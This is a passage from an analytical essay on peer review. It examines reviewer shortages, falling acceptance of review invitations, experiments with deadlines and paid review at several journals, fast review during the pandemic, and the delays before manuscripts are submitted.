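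They call this an underestimate, and a comparison with biomedicine suggests it may be a large one. Kovanis, Porcher and colleagues (2016), in *The Global Burden of Journal Peer Review in the Biomedical Literature*, estimated that the 1.1 million articles indexed in 2015 by MEDLINE, the main part of PubMed, required 9.0 million reviews and 63.4 million hours. That is about eight reviews per published article, compared with fewer than five in Aczel and colleagues' estimate. The estimates differ mainly because Kovanis and colleagues assumed more rejections and resubmissions, and a second round of review for 90% of the manuscripts that went to reviewers. At eight reviews per article, the worldwide total for 2020 would be nearly 40 million. Neither team had good data on how many manuscripts go to a second round, so the true number could lie between the two estimates or above both.

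Much peer review repeats earlier work, because a rejected manuscript usually gets new reviewers at the next journal. Aczel and colleagues calculate that passing reviews on to the next journal could save about 28 million hours a year, if each published article then needed one fewer review.

Kovanis and colleagues then asked whether biomedicine has enough reviewers. Active reviewers completed about five reviews a year on average, so journals needed about 1.8 million reviewers in 2015. If everyone who co-authored a paper that year counts as a potential reviewer, there were 6.4 million, 249% more than needed. If only first and last authors count, there were 2.1 million, 15% more than needed.

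Treating this count of potential reviewers as reviewer capacity assumes that any author can review any paper, and that every author would accept as many invitations as the average active reviewer does now. The narrowest estimate also depends on the source used for the number of reviews per person. Kovanis and colleagues took that number from Publons, a website where reviewers log their work. When they used records from the journal *Nature Materials* instead, demand exceeded the narrowest supply by 120%, although they regard that journal as an extreme case.

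The more reliable finding is that researchers share the work unevenly. Depending on who counts as a potential reviewer, 20% of researchers did between 69% and 94% of the reviews. The busiest 5% of active reviewers contributed 18.9 million hours, 30% of the total, and spent at least 13% of their research time reviewing. If researchers shared the work equally, each would write between 1.4 and 4.2 reviews a year.

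Submission records from four ecology journals show a similar imbalance. Petchey, Fox and Haddon (2014), in *Imbalance in Individual Researcher's Peer Review Activities*, compared the number of reviews researchers wrote for these journals with the number their own submissions required. Depending on the assumptions, 12% to 44% of researchers did more than twice their share and 20% to 52% did less than half. Some of those who did less may have reviewed for other journals.

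Moreno (2026), who edits the *Journal of Complex Networks*, argues in *Peer Review at Capacity* that the shortage of reviewers is mainly a problem of distribution, incentives, matching and coordination. Editors keep returning to a small group of visible, reliable people, who become overloaded and stop answering. A paper in the journal may combine statistical physics, computer science and an applied subject, and no single reviewer can judge all of it. The number of people with the right expertise who are also independent, free and willing is much smaller than the number of qualified scientists.

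Demand has meanwhile grown quickly. Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues (2024), in *The strain on scientific publishing*, found that journals indexed in both Scopus and Web of Science published 47% more articles in 2022 than in 2016, or about 6.6% growth a year. They say the number of practising scientists grew little, if at all, so the writing, reviewing and editing work per scientist rose sharply. Part of the growth came from publishers that ran many special issues with short turnaround times.

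As a rough calculation, suppose demand for biomedical reviews rose by 47% after 2015 and the number of potential reviewers stayed the same. The 15% surplus of reviewers would become a shortfall of about 22%, and the 249% surplus would shrink to about 137%. The assumption is pessimistic, because new papers bring new authors who can also review. Hanson and colleagues' figure also covers all of science, not just biomedicine. On these numbers, there is still no overall shortage if editors can and will invite junior co-authors, but there may well be one if they invite only senior authors. Draux found, in an analysis for Dimensions, that demand for reviewers had outpaced supply in many fields, particularly the humanities and social sciences.

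### Are reviewers harder to find?

Many editors say reviewers are hard to find. In an editorial for *Acta Odontologica Scandinavica*, a dental journal, Holmstrup (2024) reports that the journal invited an average of 2 to 3 reviewers per submission in 2006–2010 and 6 to 7 in 2019–2024. Inviting 20 people to get two reviewers is no longer unusual there. Zimmer and Bousquet (2026), the current and former editors-in-chief of *Fundamental & Clinical Pharmacology*, write in *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* that journals often contact 30 or 40.

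Zupanc tested this complaint against the records of the *Journal of Comparative Physiology A*. From 2014 to 2021 the journal received 1,097 new manuscripts and sent 3,776 invitations. The yearly average varied between 3.0 and 4.1 invitations per submission, with no trend. People answered within about two days, and at least 95% of those who agreed to review submitted a report. The one thing that got worse was lateness, since late reviewers kept the journal waiting about twice as long by the end. Zupanc suggests that editors remember the few manuscripts that needed 20 or 40 invitations and generalise from them. Zimmer and Bousquet's own figures give this some support. Their journal received 500 submissions in 2024 and approached more than 2,000 experts, or about four per submission. (The figure for manuscripts that went to review must be higher, because the journal rejects some at the desk.)

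The fisheries journals fall in between. Midway and colleagues examined 6,606 manuscripts from 2011 to 2021 and found that invitations per manuscript rose by 2% to 7% a year at four of the six journals and stayed flat at the other two. Yearly averages ranged from 3.7 to 5.3 invitations in 2011 and from 5.2 to 7.2 in 2021. Review times hardly changed, but they are measured from when a reviewer agrees, so they exclude any extra time editors spent finding reviewers.

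| Journals | Period | Invitations per manuscript | Reviews per 100 invitations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Journal of Comparative Physiology A* | 2014–2021 | 3.0–4.1, no trend | 61 |
| *Quantum* (physics) | to 2018 | 3.8 in the first round | 49 |
| Six fisheries journals | 2011–2021 | 3.7–5.3 in 2011, 5.2–7.2 in 2021 | 44 |
| Serbian chemistry journal, biochemistry section | 2011–2014 | 5.6 | 43 |
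| *Acta Odontologica Scandinavica* | 2006–2010 and 2019–2024 | 2–3, then 6–7 | Not given |

(The first two rates include second-round reviews by people who had already agreed once, which makes them look better.)

These results can all be true. Zupanc's journal serves a small community, and its editors know many of the reviewers and write the invitations themselves, often with a personal note. Zupanc cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals from 2003 to 2015, which found that invitations became less likely to produce a review at four of them. Assistants sent the invitations at three of those four, while editors sent their own at the two journals with no decline. The editors' personal approach may have made the difference, but six journals are too few to prove it.

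As submissions grow, editors also have to invite reviewers they don't know. Submissions to *Fundamental & Clinical Pharmacology* rose from about 120 a year in 2010–2012 to more than 500 a year from 2022. At the ecology journals, people who received more invitations in a year were less likely to accept one. But the journals had widened their reviewer pool, so the average person received no more invitations from them than before. If those reviewers were tired, it was because of requests from elsewhere.

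Part of the disagreement may also come from the denominator. Zupanc counts invitations per submission, whereas Midway and colleagues count only manuscripts that went to reviewers. Suppose a journal receives 100 manuscripts, rejects 20 at the desk and sends 4 invitations for each of the rest, or 3.2 per submission. If it later rejects 45 at the desk and needs 6 invitations for each of the rest, the figure rises only to 3.3, even though reviewers have become much harder to find.

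The period covered probably matters most, because Zupanc's data stop in 2021 and the best evidence across publishers shows that reviewers have become much harder to recruit since 2018. The *2026 Future of Peer Review Report*, published in May, comes from Silverchair (2026), which owns ScholarOne, a manuscript system that handles about a quarter of the world's scholarly articles, in all fields. It shows that editors needed an average of 2.3 invitations to secure one review in 2018 and now need 4.5. An earlier series from Publons rose only from 1.9 in 2013 to 2.4 in 2017, so most of the increase is recent. *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), a summary by NISO, the US information-standards organisation, reports the same change as a fall in the acceptance rate from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024.

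The pool of reviewers in ScholarOne grew by 54% over roughly the same years, and the number of invitations slightly more than doubled. Twice as many invitations, accepted half as often, yield about the same number of people who agree to review, so the larger pool has not produced many more reviews. Submissions to ScholarOne journals were 33% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Silverchair sells its software to publishers and has an interest in the subject, but these are counts from its own system, and its starting figure for 2018 fits the older journal records.

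The same data allow a rough estimate of how long the search for reviewers takes. According to Silverchair, editors wait a combined 407 days per 100 invitations for people who decline or never answer. Since 78 of the 100 fail, that is about 5 days per failed invitation. An editor has to send about nine invitations to find two reviewers, and seven of them fail. If the editor fills both places at the same time, the search includes about 18 days of waiting for people who will not review. At the 2018 acceptance rate, with the same wait per failed invitation, the total would have been about 7 days.

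PubMed's median acceptance delay nevertheless stayed close to 100 days until the end of 2023. Editors may have made up the time by inviting more reviewers at once or by rejecting more manuscripts without review, and Silverchair reports that desk rejections have risen with submissions. They may also have settled for whoever agreed to review. Moreno worries about this last possibility because shallow reviews are harder to notice than delays.

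### Why researchers decline

The most common reason researchers give for declining to review is that the manuscript is outside their field. According to the publishing-services company Integra, 71% of respondents to a 2018 Publons survey gave this reason, and 42% cited workload. Sven Fund, who runs the reviewer-recognition company ReviewerCredits, said in 2025 that about three in four invitations fail and that many are a bad match. Felisi and colleagues also rank lack of expertise first and lack of time second. They add that increasing specialisation makes the right reviewer harder to find, and that reviewing competes for time with researchers' own funded work.

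These answers may overstate lack of expertise as a reason for declining reviews. A researcher who doesn't want to review can politely say that the topic is unfamiliar, and respondents could choose more than one reason. The survey also doesn't show how often each reason applies, so a person who declined one invitation in ten years because of a poor match could count the same as someone who receives a misdirected request every week.

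Some reasons fit neither category. *Why do researchers decline reviewer invitations?* (Hadler-Olsen, 2025) responds to an editorial by Holmstrup that appealed to researchers' consciences. Hadler-Olsen argues that researchers know they should review, but pressure to publish leads authors to split their work into more and thinner papers, and spam from predatory journals buries genuine invitations. More of the manuscripts Hadler-Olsen receives look like unpolished drafts, and reviewing them means doing work the senior authors should have done. This is one researcher's experience, but it suggests that each review may take longer as authors submit more papers.

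AI could help reviewers who lack time by reducing the work in each review. Moreno would have journals check references, ethics statements and data availability before sending a manuscript to reviewers. Hadler-Olsen wants journals to check readability as well and thinks AI could help. If these checks cut a six-hour review to four, more people might agree to review. Given the hours above, the saving for people who had already agreed would be small.

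Where the problem is a lack of expertise, software that compares a manuscript with researchers' publications could send fewer invitations to the wrong people and find suitable reviewers the editor doesn't know. Silverchair also thinks that poor targeting is part of the problem, and that editors rely most on the search methods that work worst. According to NISO's summary, reviewers in East and Southeast Asia accept more often than those in the United States, Britain and Western Europe. Felisi and colleagues cite older ScholarOne data in which more than 96% of editors worked in established research regions and tended to invite people nearby. Reviewers in emerging regions accepted and completed more of their invitations, but wrote only 18.9% of the reviews between 2013 and 2017.

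Better targeting of reviewer invitations could save more time than faster reviewing. Halving failed invitations would shorten each search for reviewers by about 9 days and raise the share of invitations accepted to about 36%, still below its 2018 level. Halving the hours spent on each review would save a reviewer three hours per round.

Matching software can identify a qualified reviewer in seconds, but a reviewer who doesn't know the editor may still ignore the invitation. Silverchair found that acceptance rates were highest when reviewers were found through an existing relationship, and in Mrowinski and colleagues' records the editor's acquaintances were almost three times as likely as strangers to deliver a review.

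## Speeding up review without AI: deadlines, payment and the pandemic

A reviewer needs about six hours to complete a report, but it often arrives three or four weeks after the invitation. Journals should therefore be able to get reports sooner without asking reviewers to work faster, and several have tried. Some set shorter deadlines, paid reviewers or recruited them before manuscripts arrived. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many journals prioritized papers on the disease. People did all the reviewing in each case, so if their reports were as good as before, the time saved came mostly from reducing coordination delays.

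### A shorter deadline and a gift card

The best-designed test comes from economics, where review is slower than in medicine. Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, randomly assigned referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to four groups. The control group kept the journal's usual deadline of 45 days from the invitation. The second group had 28 days, and the third had 28 days and a $100 Amazon gift card for meeting the deadline. The fourth group kept the 45-day deadline, but the journal told these referees that it would publish their turnaround times by name. A week before the deadline, the journal sent a reminder to everyone who had not yet submitted a report. The experiment involved about 1,500 referees, and the main results come from the 2,423 invitations sent before the journal stopped the payments in May 2011.

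| Group | Invitations accepted | Median days from invitation to report | Length of report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 days (control) | 67.6% | 48 | Usual |
| 28 days | 64.1% | 36 | Usual |
| 28 days and $100 | 72.0% | 28 | About 100 words shorter |
| 45 days, times made public | 61.1% | About 2 fewer than control, after adjustment | About 100 words shorter |

The shorter deadline alone cut the median review time by 12 days, although referees who missed it only received another reminder. Nearly a quarter of all reports came in during the week between the reminder and the deadline, and setting an earlier deadline moved that week forward. With the gift card, almost half of the reports arrived in that final week. Of the referees offered the card, 66% met the deadline, compared with 36% of those who had the same 28 days and no payment.

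Chetty and colleagues tested whether the offer of money had attracted referees who were already fast. In earlier reviews for the journal, those who accepted in the paid group had been no quicker than the others. The researchers also calculated a worst case, in which everyone whom the money had persuaded to accept was among the fastest, and found that 61% would still have met the deadline.

The evidence on quality is weaker. Editors followed the referee's recommendation equally often in all four groups. Unpaid referees with the 28-day deadline wrote reports as long as those in the control group, while paid referees wrote about 11% less. Neither measure shows whether a hurried referee missed an error, because an editor can follow bad advice and a referee can write a long report without noticing the main problem. But the unpaid referees wrote just as much with 17 fewer days than the control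 group, so they probably would not have spent the extra days thinking about the manuscript.

The faster reviews for this journal did not appear to delay reviews elsewhere. Chetty and colleagues looked at the same referees' work for 20 other journals from the same publisher, Elsevier, and found no difference between the groups, with a median of about 56 days in each. Once the payments stopped, referees who had been paid were no slower than those who had only ever had the deadline, which suggests that payment had not made them less willing to review for free.

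Publishing referees' review times had a small effect overall, and one referee withdrew in protest. It did speed up reviews by tenured professors, who responded least to deadlines and money. The journal later gave all its referees four weeks to complete their reviews.

Many biomedical journals already ask for reports within two or three weeks, so they can't expect to gain 12 days by shortening their deadlines. Chetty and colleagues estimate that each day cut from the deadline saved 0.72 days. Nobody has tested whether that rate holds at shorter deadlines, but if it did, a journal that went from 21 days to 14 would get its reports about five days sooner.

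### $250 at a medical journal

*Critical Care Medicine*, an intensive care journal, ran the first experiment with paid review in medicine. One of its editors, David Maslove, had struggled to find reviewers when submissions surged during the pandemic. Cotton, Alam and colleagues (2025) report in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* that for six months from September 2023, the journal alternated every two weeks between invitations offering $250 for a review and its usual letter. They call the trial quasi-randomised because the date of the invitation, rather than random assignment, determined who got the offer.

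The journal sent 715 invitations for 131 manuscripts. Reviewers accepted 52.7% of the invitations that offered money and 47.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The paid invitations led to a report 49.8% of the time and the unpaid ones 42.2%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Of the reviewers who agreed, 94% of the paid group and 88% of the unpaid group delivered a report. The median report took 11 days with payment and 12 without.

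NeuroDojo's *A test of pay for peer review* (2025), an academic's blog post on the trial, highlights the share of invitations that produced a report within two weeks, which is probably what an editor cares about most. That share rose from about 32% to about 42%, a larger gain than the one-day difference in the median suggests, because the median leaves out people who never sent a report.

The 414 paid invitations produced 206 reports, compared with about 175 expected at the unpaid rate. The journal therefore spent $51,500 to get about 31 extra reports, or roughly $1,700 each, because it also paid people who would have reviewed for nothing. In an earlier summary of the trial, *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, the team estimated that paying every reviewer would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year. Cotton told Chagas (2025), in *Peer review in the spotlight*, that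 the effects were probably too small to justify the expense at most journals, except in a crisis such as a pandemic.

Even the modest effect is uncertain. The trial's supplement to *Effect of incentives on peer review completion* (Maslove and Cotton, 2025) shows that 54% of the journal's invitations led to a report in the first half of 2023, when no reviewers were paid. This was a higher rate than for the paid invitations in the trial. The earlier figure may count different kinds of manuscript, but a gain of under eight points is hard to interpret when the rate can change by ten points within a year. The editors saw no difference in quality, with a median score of 75 out of 100 in both groups, though they scored only 62% of the reports.

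### Contracted reviewers at *Biology Open*

A year later, *Biology Open*, a journal from the British non-profit publisher The Company of Biologists, recruited 80 reviewers in advance and had them sign contracts. Its editor-in-chief, Daniel Gorelick, thought that peer review should not take a month. *Fast & Fair peer review* (Gorelick and Clark, 2025) reports on a pilot from July to December 2024 that included all manuscripts handled by two of the journal's ten academic editors.

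Each reviewer agreed to return a report within four working days. Some received a retainer of £600 a quarter, for which they had to take up to three manuscripts. Others worked as freelancers for £220 a manuscript and had one working day to accept or decline. The editor scored each report 0, 50 or 100. *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (European Association of Science Editors, 2025) reports that a score of 0 meant no fee and no further invitations under the scheme, while reviewers who scored 50 got advice on how to improve. All 20 manuscripts in the pilot got a first decision within seven working days, with a mean of 4.6. Freelancers were better value than reviewers on a retainer, who were paid the same even in quarters when few suitable manuscripts arrived.

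In March 2025 the journal began making this the normal route for new submissions. Gorelick and Clark reported that year's results in a second preprint, which Research Information summarises in *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days*. Manuscripts in the scheme received a first decision after a mean of 5.5 working days, compared with 37.7 working days (more than seven weeks) for those that went through ordinary review.

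Much of the difference comes from how reviewers responded to invitations. Contracted reviewers accepted 67% of them and ordinary reviewers 23%, which is about the rate that Silverchair reports across all fields. Among contracted reviewers, 13% did not answer, against 39% of the others. Of those who accepted, 98% delivered a report under the scheme and 87% outside it. These rates imply about 66 reports per 100 invitations to contracted reviewers and 20 per 100 to the others, so an editor who wanted two reports needed about three invitations under the scheme and ten without it.

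The comparison was not randomised, and the manuscripts outside the scheme may have been harder cases. Gorelick (2026), in *Biology Open 2025*, explains that a manuscript stayed outside if none of the contracted reviewers knew the subject or if a sister journal had reviewed and rejected it. Papers on unusual subjects are probably slow to review anywhere.

The figures for the whole journal avoid most of this problem because they include every reviewed paper, whichever route it took. The median time from submission to first decision after review fell from 39 days in 2024 to 8 days in 2025, and the mean fell from 46 to 17. The choice of papers can't account for a drop of that size. (The journal also took in 48 manuscripts that arrived with reviews from a sister journal, up from 25, which may have helped a little.)

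### What remains after a fast first decision

At *Biology Open*, the median time from submission to final decision fell by 29 days, from 65 to 36. The median time to first decision fell by 31 days, so the time after the first decision seems to have hardly changed, though subtracting medians gives only a rough estimate. Gorelick notes that authors have up to 90 days to revise and that the journal has no control over how long they take.

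The kidney paper described at the start was slower to publish. Its two journals each took 70 days to reach a first decision. If each had taken 8 days, total latency would have fallen by 40%, from 308 days to 184. The new mouse experiment, which took 91 days, would make up about half of the remaining time. Copy-editing, the second round of review and the move between journals would account for most of the rest.

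The £220 payment covers the whole manuscript rather than each round, so the scheme may also speed up second rounds. The published figures do not report first and second rounds separately.

### Cost and quality

The pilot cost £50,000 to £60,000. EASE breaks this down into £16,820 for reviewers, £5,815 for lawyers to draft the contracts, and £28,000 to £38,000 for staff and software. That comes to more than £2,000 per manuscript, although much of this went on setup costs. A critique on PREreview, a website where researchers review preprints, estimates that a permanent scheme would cost £500 to £1,000 per article.

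Reviewer fees alone are £440 for a manuscript with two reviewers and £660 with three. A journal that charges only for accepted papers must also recover the fees for rejected ones. Under the scheme, *Biology Open* accepted 59% of the manuscripts it sent to reviewers, so two reviews per manuscript come to about £750 for each article it accepts. If every biomedical journal paid £220 for each of the nine million reviews that Kovanis and colleagues estimated for 2015, they would spend about £2 billion a year.

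The quality of the contracted reviews is harder to judge. In the pilot every report scored 100, and in 2025 contracted reviewers wrote fewer low-scoring reports than ordinary reviewers did. But the editors who gave the scores knew which reviewers were under contract, as PREreview objects, and a three-point scale cannot distinguish a good report from an excellent one. Editors may also hesitate to give a 0 that costs a colleague £220. Gorelick argues that rigour did not suffer, since the journal's acceptance rate stayed between 33% and 35% for three years. The steady rate suggests that reviewers did not become more lenient, but careless reviewers could reject the same share of papers and choose the wrong ones. Nobody has yet planted errors in manuscripts to test whether reviewers with four days find fewer than reviewers with four weeks.

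### Why one fee worked so much better than the other

In 2024, £220 was worth about $280, so the two biomedical journals offered reviewers nearly the same amount. Review became a day faster at one journal and more than six weeks faster at the other.

| | *Journal of Public Economics* | *Critical Care Medicine* | *Biology Open* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fee | $100 | $250 | £220 |
| What earned it | A report within 28 days of the invitation | A completed review | An adequate report within 4 working days |
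| Invitations accepted, without and with the fee | 64% and 72% | 48% and 53% | 23% and 67% |
| Time without the fee | 36 days per report (median) | 12 days per report (median) | 37.7 working days to first decision (mean) |
| Time with the fee | 28 days | 11 days | 5.5 working days |

Part of the explanation is that *Critical Care Medicine* had much less delay to remove. Its unpaid reviewers already accepted almost half of their invitations, while ordinary reviewers for *Biology Open* accepted fewer than a quarter. Unpaid reviewers for *Critical Care Medicine* reported in 12 days, so a fee that halved that time would have saved six days.

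The two journals also timed different things. The 11 and 12 days at *Critical Care Medicine* are how long individual reviewers took, while the *Biology Open* figures run from submission to the editor's decision and include the search for reviewers. If payment let editors send fewer invitations, the reviewer times at *Critical Care Medicine* would miss some of the benefit. That missed benefit can't have been very large, since payment raised the yield only from 42 to 50 reports per 100 invitations.

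The conditions of payment probably mattered more than the amount. At the economics journal, half of the paid reports arrived in the last week before the offer ended, which suggests that people respond to a payment they are about to lose. *Critical Care Medicine* apparently paid for any completed review, even if it was late, while *Biology Open* paid only for reviews that arrived on time.

*Biology Open* recruited its reviewers before the manuscripts arrived, and they had already agreed to its terms. The Company of Biologists asks applicants for a PhD and ideally at least five more years of research, and its call for reviewers, *Fast & Fair peer review*, states the one-day and four-day limits at the start. The 67% acceptance rate therefore comes from people who volunteered for fast work, and a journal that sent the same offer to reviewers who had not signed up in advance should not expect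 to match it.

A 2026 pilot in immunology and cancer biology suggests that people are more likely to review a paper if they have agreed in advance to take part. In *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes*, McGargill, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested journal-independent peer review. People with no connection to the project accepted 8.6% of invitations, while people who had already enrolled accepted 59%. The enrolled reviewers had chosen to take part, so they may have been unusually keen. Acceptance among newcomers rose to 53% when a member of the project's advisory board whom they knew followed up by email.

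Editors also got faster at work that doesn't involve reviewers. The median time to a desk rejection at *Biology Open* fell from 7 days in 2023 to 3 in 2024 and 2 in 2025, although no fee or contract applied to that step. Gorelick had complained in the review of the year *Biology Open 2024*, and in an earlier editorial, that desk rejections should not take a week, and the staff and editors seem to have taken notice. The journal also started publishing its reviews in 2025, so several things changed at once.

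No trial has offered reviewers the contract and the deadline without payment. Judging by the evidence from economics, a deadline costs less than payment, and payment adds to its effect. At a journal where three in four invitations to review fail, keeping a list of willing reviewers probably saves more time than either.

### Whether the gains would last

*Biology Open* is small, with 152 research articles published in 2025. It competes for reviewers' time with journals that pay nothing, so its £220 payment stands out. If every journal offered the same, the payment would give reviewers no reason to put its papers first. Chetty and colleagues found no harm to other journals when one journal paid, but their experiment can't show what would happen if they all did.

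Payment could also discourage people who now review out of duty. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* warns that some may decide their effort is worth more than the fee, and that journals could not easily go back to unpaid review. It accepts that modest payments have sped up review, at least in the short run.

A smaller fee might be enough at some journals. *Pathogens and Immunity* pays $50 for a timely review and, according to *The Biomedical Publications Industry Must Change*, sends its first decision after a median of 14 days. There is no comparison with a period before the payments, and if the median includes desk rejections, it understates how long review takes.

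### The pandemic

In 2020, medical journals tried to speed up without paying anyone. Horbach (2020), in *Pandemic publishing*, compared 669 articles published by 14 medical journals before the pandemic and in its first months. Papers on the coronavirus took 49% less time from submission to publication than papers published before the pandemic. Peer review was shortened by more days than any other stage. Horbach found no acceleration for papers on other subjects.

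This was possible partly because editors put coronavirus papers first, and reviewers had an obvious reason to do the same. A group of publishers that included PLOS, Hindawi and *eLife* also asked researchers to volunteer as rapid reviewers. *Biology Open* later paid reviewers on a similar list. Some of the time that journals saved in 2020 came from asking authors for less work. With laboratories closed, *eLife* announced that it would ask for fewer new experiments during revision.

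This kind of priority is hard to extend to every manuscript. An editor can move one manuscript in ten to the front of the queue, but the other nine then wait at least as long as before. The surge in submissions also caused problems later, such as the backlog at *PLOS ONE*.

In *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research*, Jung, Di Santo and colleagues (2021) compared 686 clinical articles on COVID-19 with earlier articles from the same journals. Journals accepted the COVID-19 articles after a median of 13 days and the earlier ones after 110. The COVID-19 articles scored lower on methodological quality in every type of study.

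Fast review did not necessarily cause the low scores. Quality scales of this sort mostly assess how researchers designed and ran a study, such as whether it had a proper comparison group, and it is too late to add one by the time a reviewer reads the manuscript. Doctors in early 2020 were writing up whatever patients they had. Stricter journals could still have rejected these papers, and in an ordinary year many would have. The lower scores therefore probably reflect both hurried research and lower standards for urgent subjects, but the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

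The best-known failure of the period was a study of the drug hydroxychloroquine that *The Lancet* published in May 2020, based on hospital records from a company called Surgisphere. Readers who knew the hospitals noticed that the numbers were implausible, and within a week more than a hundred researchers had signed an open letter questioning the data. Surgisphere would not let independent auditors see the records, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper on 4 June, thirteen days after publishing it. *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another Surgisphere paper on the same day. Reviewers at most medical journals do not see the raw data, so both papers might well have passed even with another month of ordinary review.

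Retractions are also a poor measure of whether pandemic review was worse. Yeo-Teh and Tang (2020) called the early retraction rate for COVID-19 papers alarming. Abritis, Marcus and Oransky, of the website Retraction Watch, disputed this. Retractions usually come years after publication, but millions of people were reading COVID-19 papers as they appeared, so errors were found sooner. This raises the early retraction rate even if the papers contained no more errors than others.

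Peer review was fast during the pandemic, but the lower quality scores and the Surgisphere affair make the pandemic a weaker argument for fast review. The experiments with deadlines are better evidence because they used ordinary manuscripts and changed only the terms for reviewers.

### Software that schedules invitations

All these measures changed what reviewers were willing to do. Mrowinski, Fronczak and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial intelligence in peer review*, instead changed the order in which an editor approached reviewers. As in their earlier study of the Serbian chemistry journal, they used a simulation based on how reviewers had behaved.

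An editor's strategy in such a simulation is a rule for when to send more invitations and how many. The earlier study compared batches of a fixed size, whereas Mrowinski and colleagues now used an evolutionary algorithm to search for better rules. It starts with a set of candidate rules, tests each one in the simulation, keeps the best and makes random changes to them, then repeats these steps many times. The version they used, Cartesian genetic programming, represents each rule as a small network of arithmetic operations.

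The best evolved rule shortened the review process by 30% compared with a typical strategy designed by people, without needing a larger pool of reviewers. The program saved time without reading any manuscripts, by determining when to stop waiting for one person and write to the next, which a busy editor can easily neglect.

The result comes from a simulation that assumes reviewers will keep behaving as they did in the records. They might answer less often if more journals sent invitations in quick succession, and the rate at which reviewers accept invitations has roughly halved since the Serbian records were made. A better schedule shortens the wait for people who never reply, but it doesn't make them answer. *Biology Open* reduced the share who did not answer to 13% by agreeing terms with reviewers beforehand.

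## Writing the paper: time saved and extra papers

Deadlines and payments for reviewers shorten only the time after a journal receives a manuscript. The time between obtaining results and submitting them is often longer than the journal takes to reach a decision. How much of that earlier time a language model can save depends mainly on how much of it authors spend drafting.

### The wait before submission

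Koli, Kulkarni and Shetty (2022), in *Evaluation of Issues Affecting Time Between Study Completion, Manuscript Submission, Acceptance*, examined 300 articles published in 60 medical journals just before the pandemic. At the 39 journals that PubMed indexes, the median time was 511 days from the end of the study to submission and 131 days from submission to acceptance. How long a paper took to be submitted had almost no correlation with how long it then took to be accepted.

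The 511 days include any time lost to earlier rejections. A 2007 study by Unalp, Tonascia and Meinert, which Koli and colleagues cite, avoids this problem by measuring the time to first submission. The median clinical trial took 10 months from completion to first submission and 23 months from completion to publication, so a little under half of the wait came before the first submission.

Systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question, usually take less time to write up, counting from the last search of the literature. Tam, Lo and colleagues (2017), in *Is the information of systematic reviews published in nursing journals up-to-date?*, found a median of 167.5 days from that search to submission and 153 days from submission to acceptance. Only 52 of their 202 reviews gave both of the dates needed for the first figure. Rejections probably added little to that figure,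 because 47 of the 62 authors who answered an email had their review accepted by the first journal they tried. Reviews in medicine more broadly are faster still. Beller, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?*, found a median of 5.1 months from last search to acceptance, including the journal's own review, compared with about 13 months for the nursing reviews.

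Conservation science is much slower. Christie and colleagues examined more than 7,400 studies of ways to protect wildlife and found an average of 3.2 years between the end of data collection and publication. They estimate that only 17% of the delay occurred at the journal that published the paper, though this figure is rough because they subtracted the delay in one sample of papers from that in another. To isolate the time spent writing up, they looked at reports published outside journals, which skip peer review and rejection. These still took 1.9 years on average, compared with 2.95 for journal articles. Urgency did not seem to shorten the delay, since studies of critically endangered animals took longer to appear than studies of common ones.

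| Papers | Clock starts at | Time to submission | Time after submission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical articles, 2019 (Koli and colleagues) | End of study | 511 days | 131 days to acceptance |
| Clinical trials (Unalp, Tonascia and Meinert) | End of trial | 10 months, to first submission | About 13 months to publication |
| Systematic reviews in nursing, 2014 (Tam and colleagues) | Last literature search | 167.5 days | 153 days to acceptance |
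| Conservation science, 2009 (cited by Christie and colleagues) | End of data collection | 696 days | 402 days to publication |
| Evolutionary biology, 2009 (same source) | End of data collection | 189 days | 181 days to publication |

### What fills the months

In *Processes to manage analyses and publications*, Snow, Bell and colleagues (2014) tracked 33 papers from HALT-C, a large US trial of long-term treatment for hepatitis C. The statistical analysis took a median of 5 months and the drafting 3 months. Another 7 months passed between the trial's publications committee receiving the draft and a journal accepting the paper. The whole process took a median of 18 months from the start of the analysis.

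Instant drafting would therefore have saved at most 3 of the 18 months, or 17%. The real saving would probably have been smaller, because much of the drafting was coordination. Three or four investigators and a statistician wrote each paper and discussed it by telephone about once a month. If a draft needs three such discussions, it takes about three months however fast anyone writes. All the co-authors, the publications committee and the government institute that paid for the trial then had to approve the text. The committee twice replaced the leader of a writing group that had fallen behind.

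HALT-C was also better organised than most research. It had the equivalent of four full-time statisticians working on papers, and a committee that checked progress every month. Its papers went from the start of analysis to a finished draft in 8 months, whereas the medical articles in Koli and colleagues' sample took about 17 months from the end of the study to submission. Some of those 17 months went on rejections, but for a good part of the time probably nobody was working on the paper at all. (HALT-C had such gaps too. Its clock started only when a statistician took up a proposal, and low-priority proposals waited in a queue before that.)

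The reasons researchers give for not publishing support this reading. *Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?* (Song, Loke and Hooper, 2014) collected 54 surveys of investigators with unpublished studies. In the median survey, the investigators had never submitted 85% of those studies to a journal. The most common reason was lack of time or low priority (33%), followed by problems with authors or co-authors (10%) and rejection (6%). In *Barriers towards the publication of academic drug trials*, investigators on 20 unpublished Danish trials most often mentioned unfinished analysis and a manuscript in preparation, followed by lack of time. One said that other parts of the job had become more demanding since the trial began.

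Motive also affects how long a paper takes to appear. Among 785 trials in *Positive Outcomes Influence the Rate and Time to Publication*, the median time from completion to publication was 2.09 years for trials with a positive result and 3.21 years for those with a negative result. A negative trial needs no more words than a positive one, so the extra year must have another cause, such as authors delaying the paper or journals rejecting it.

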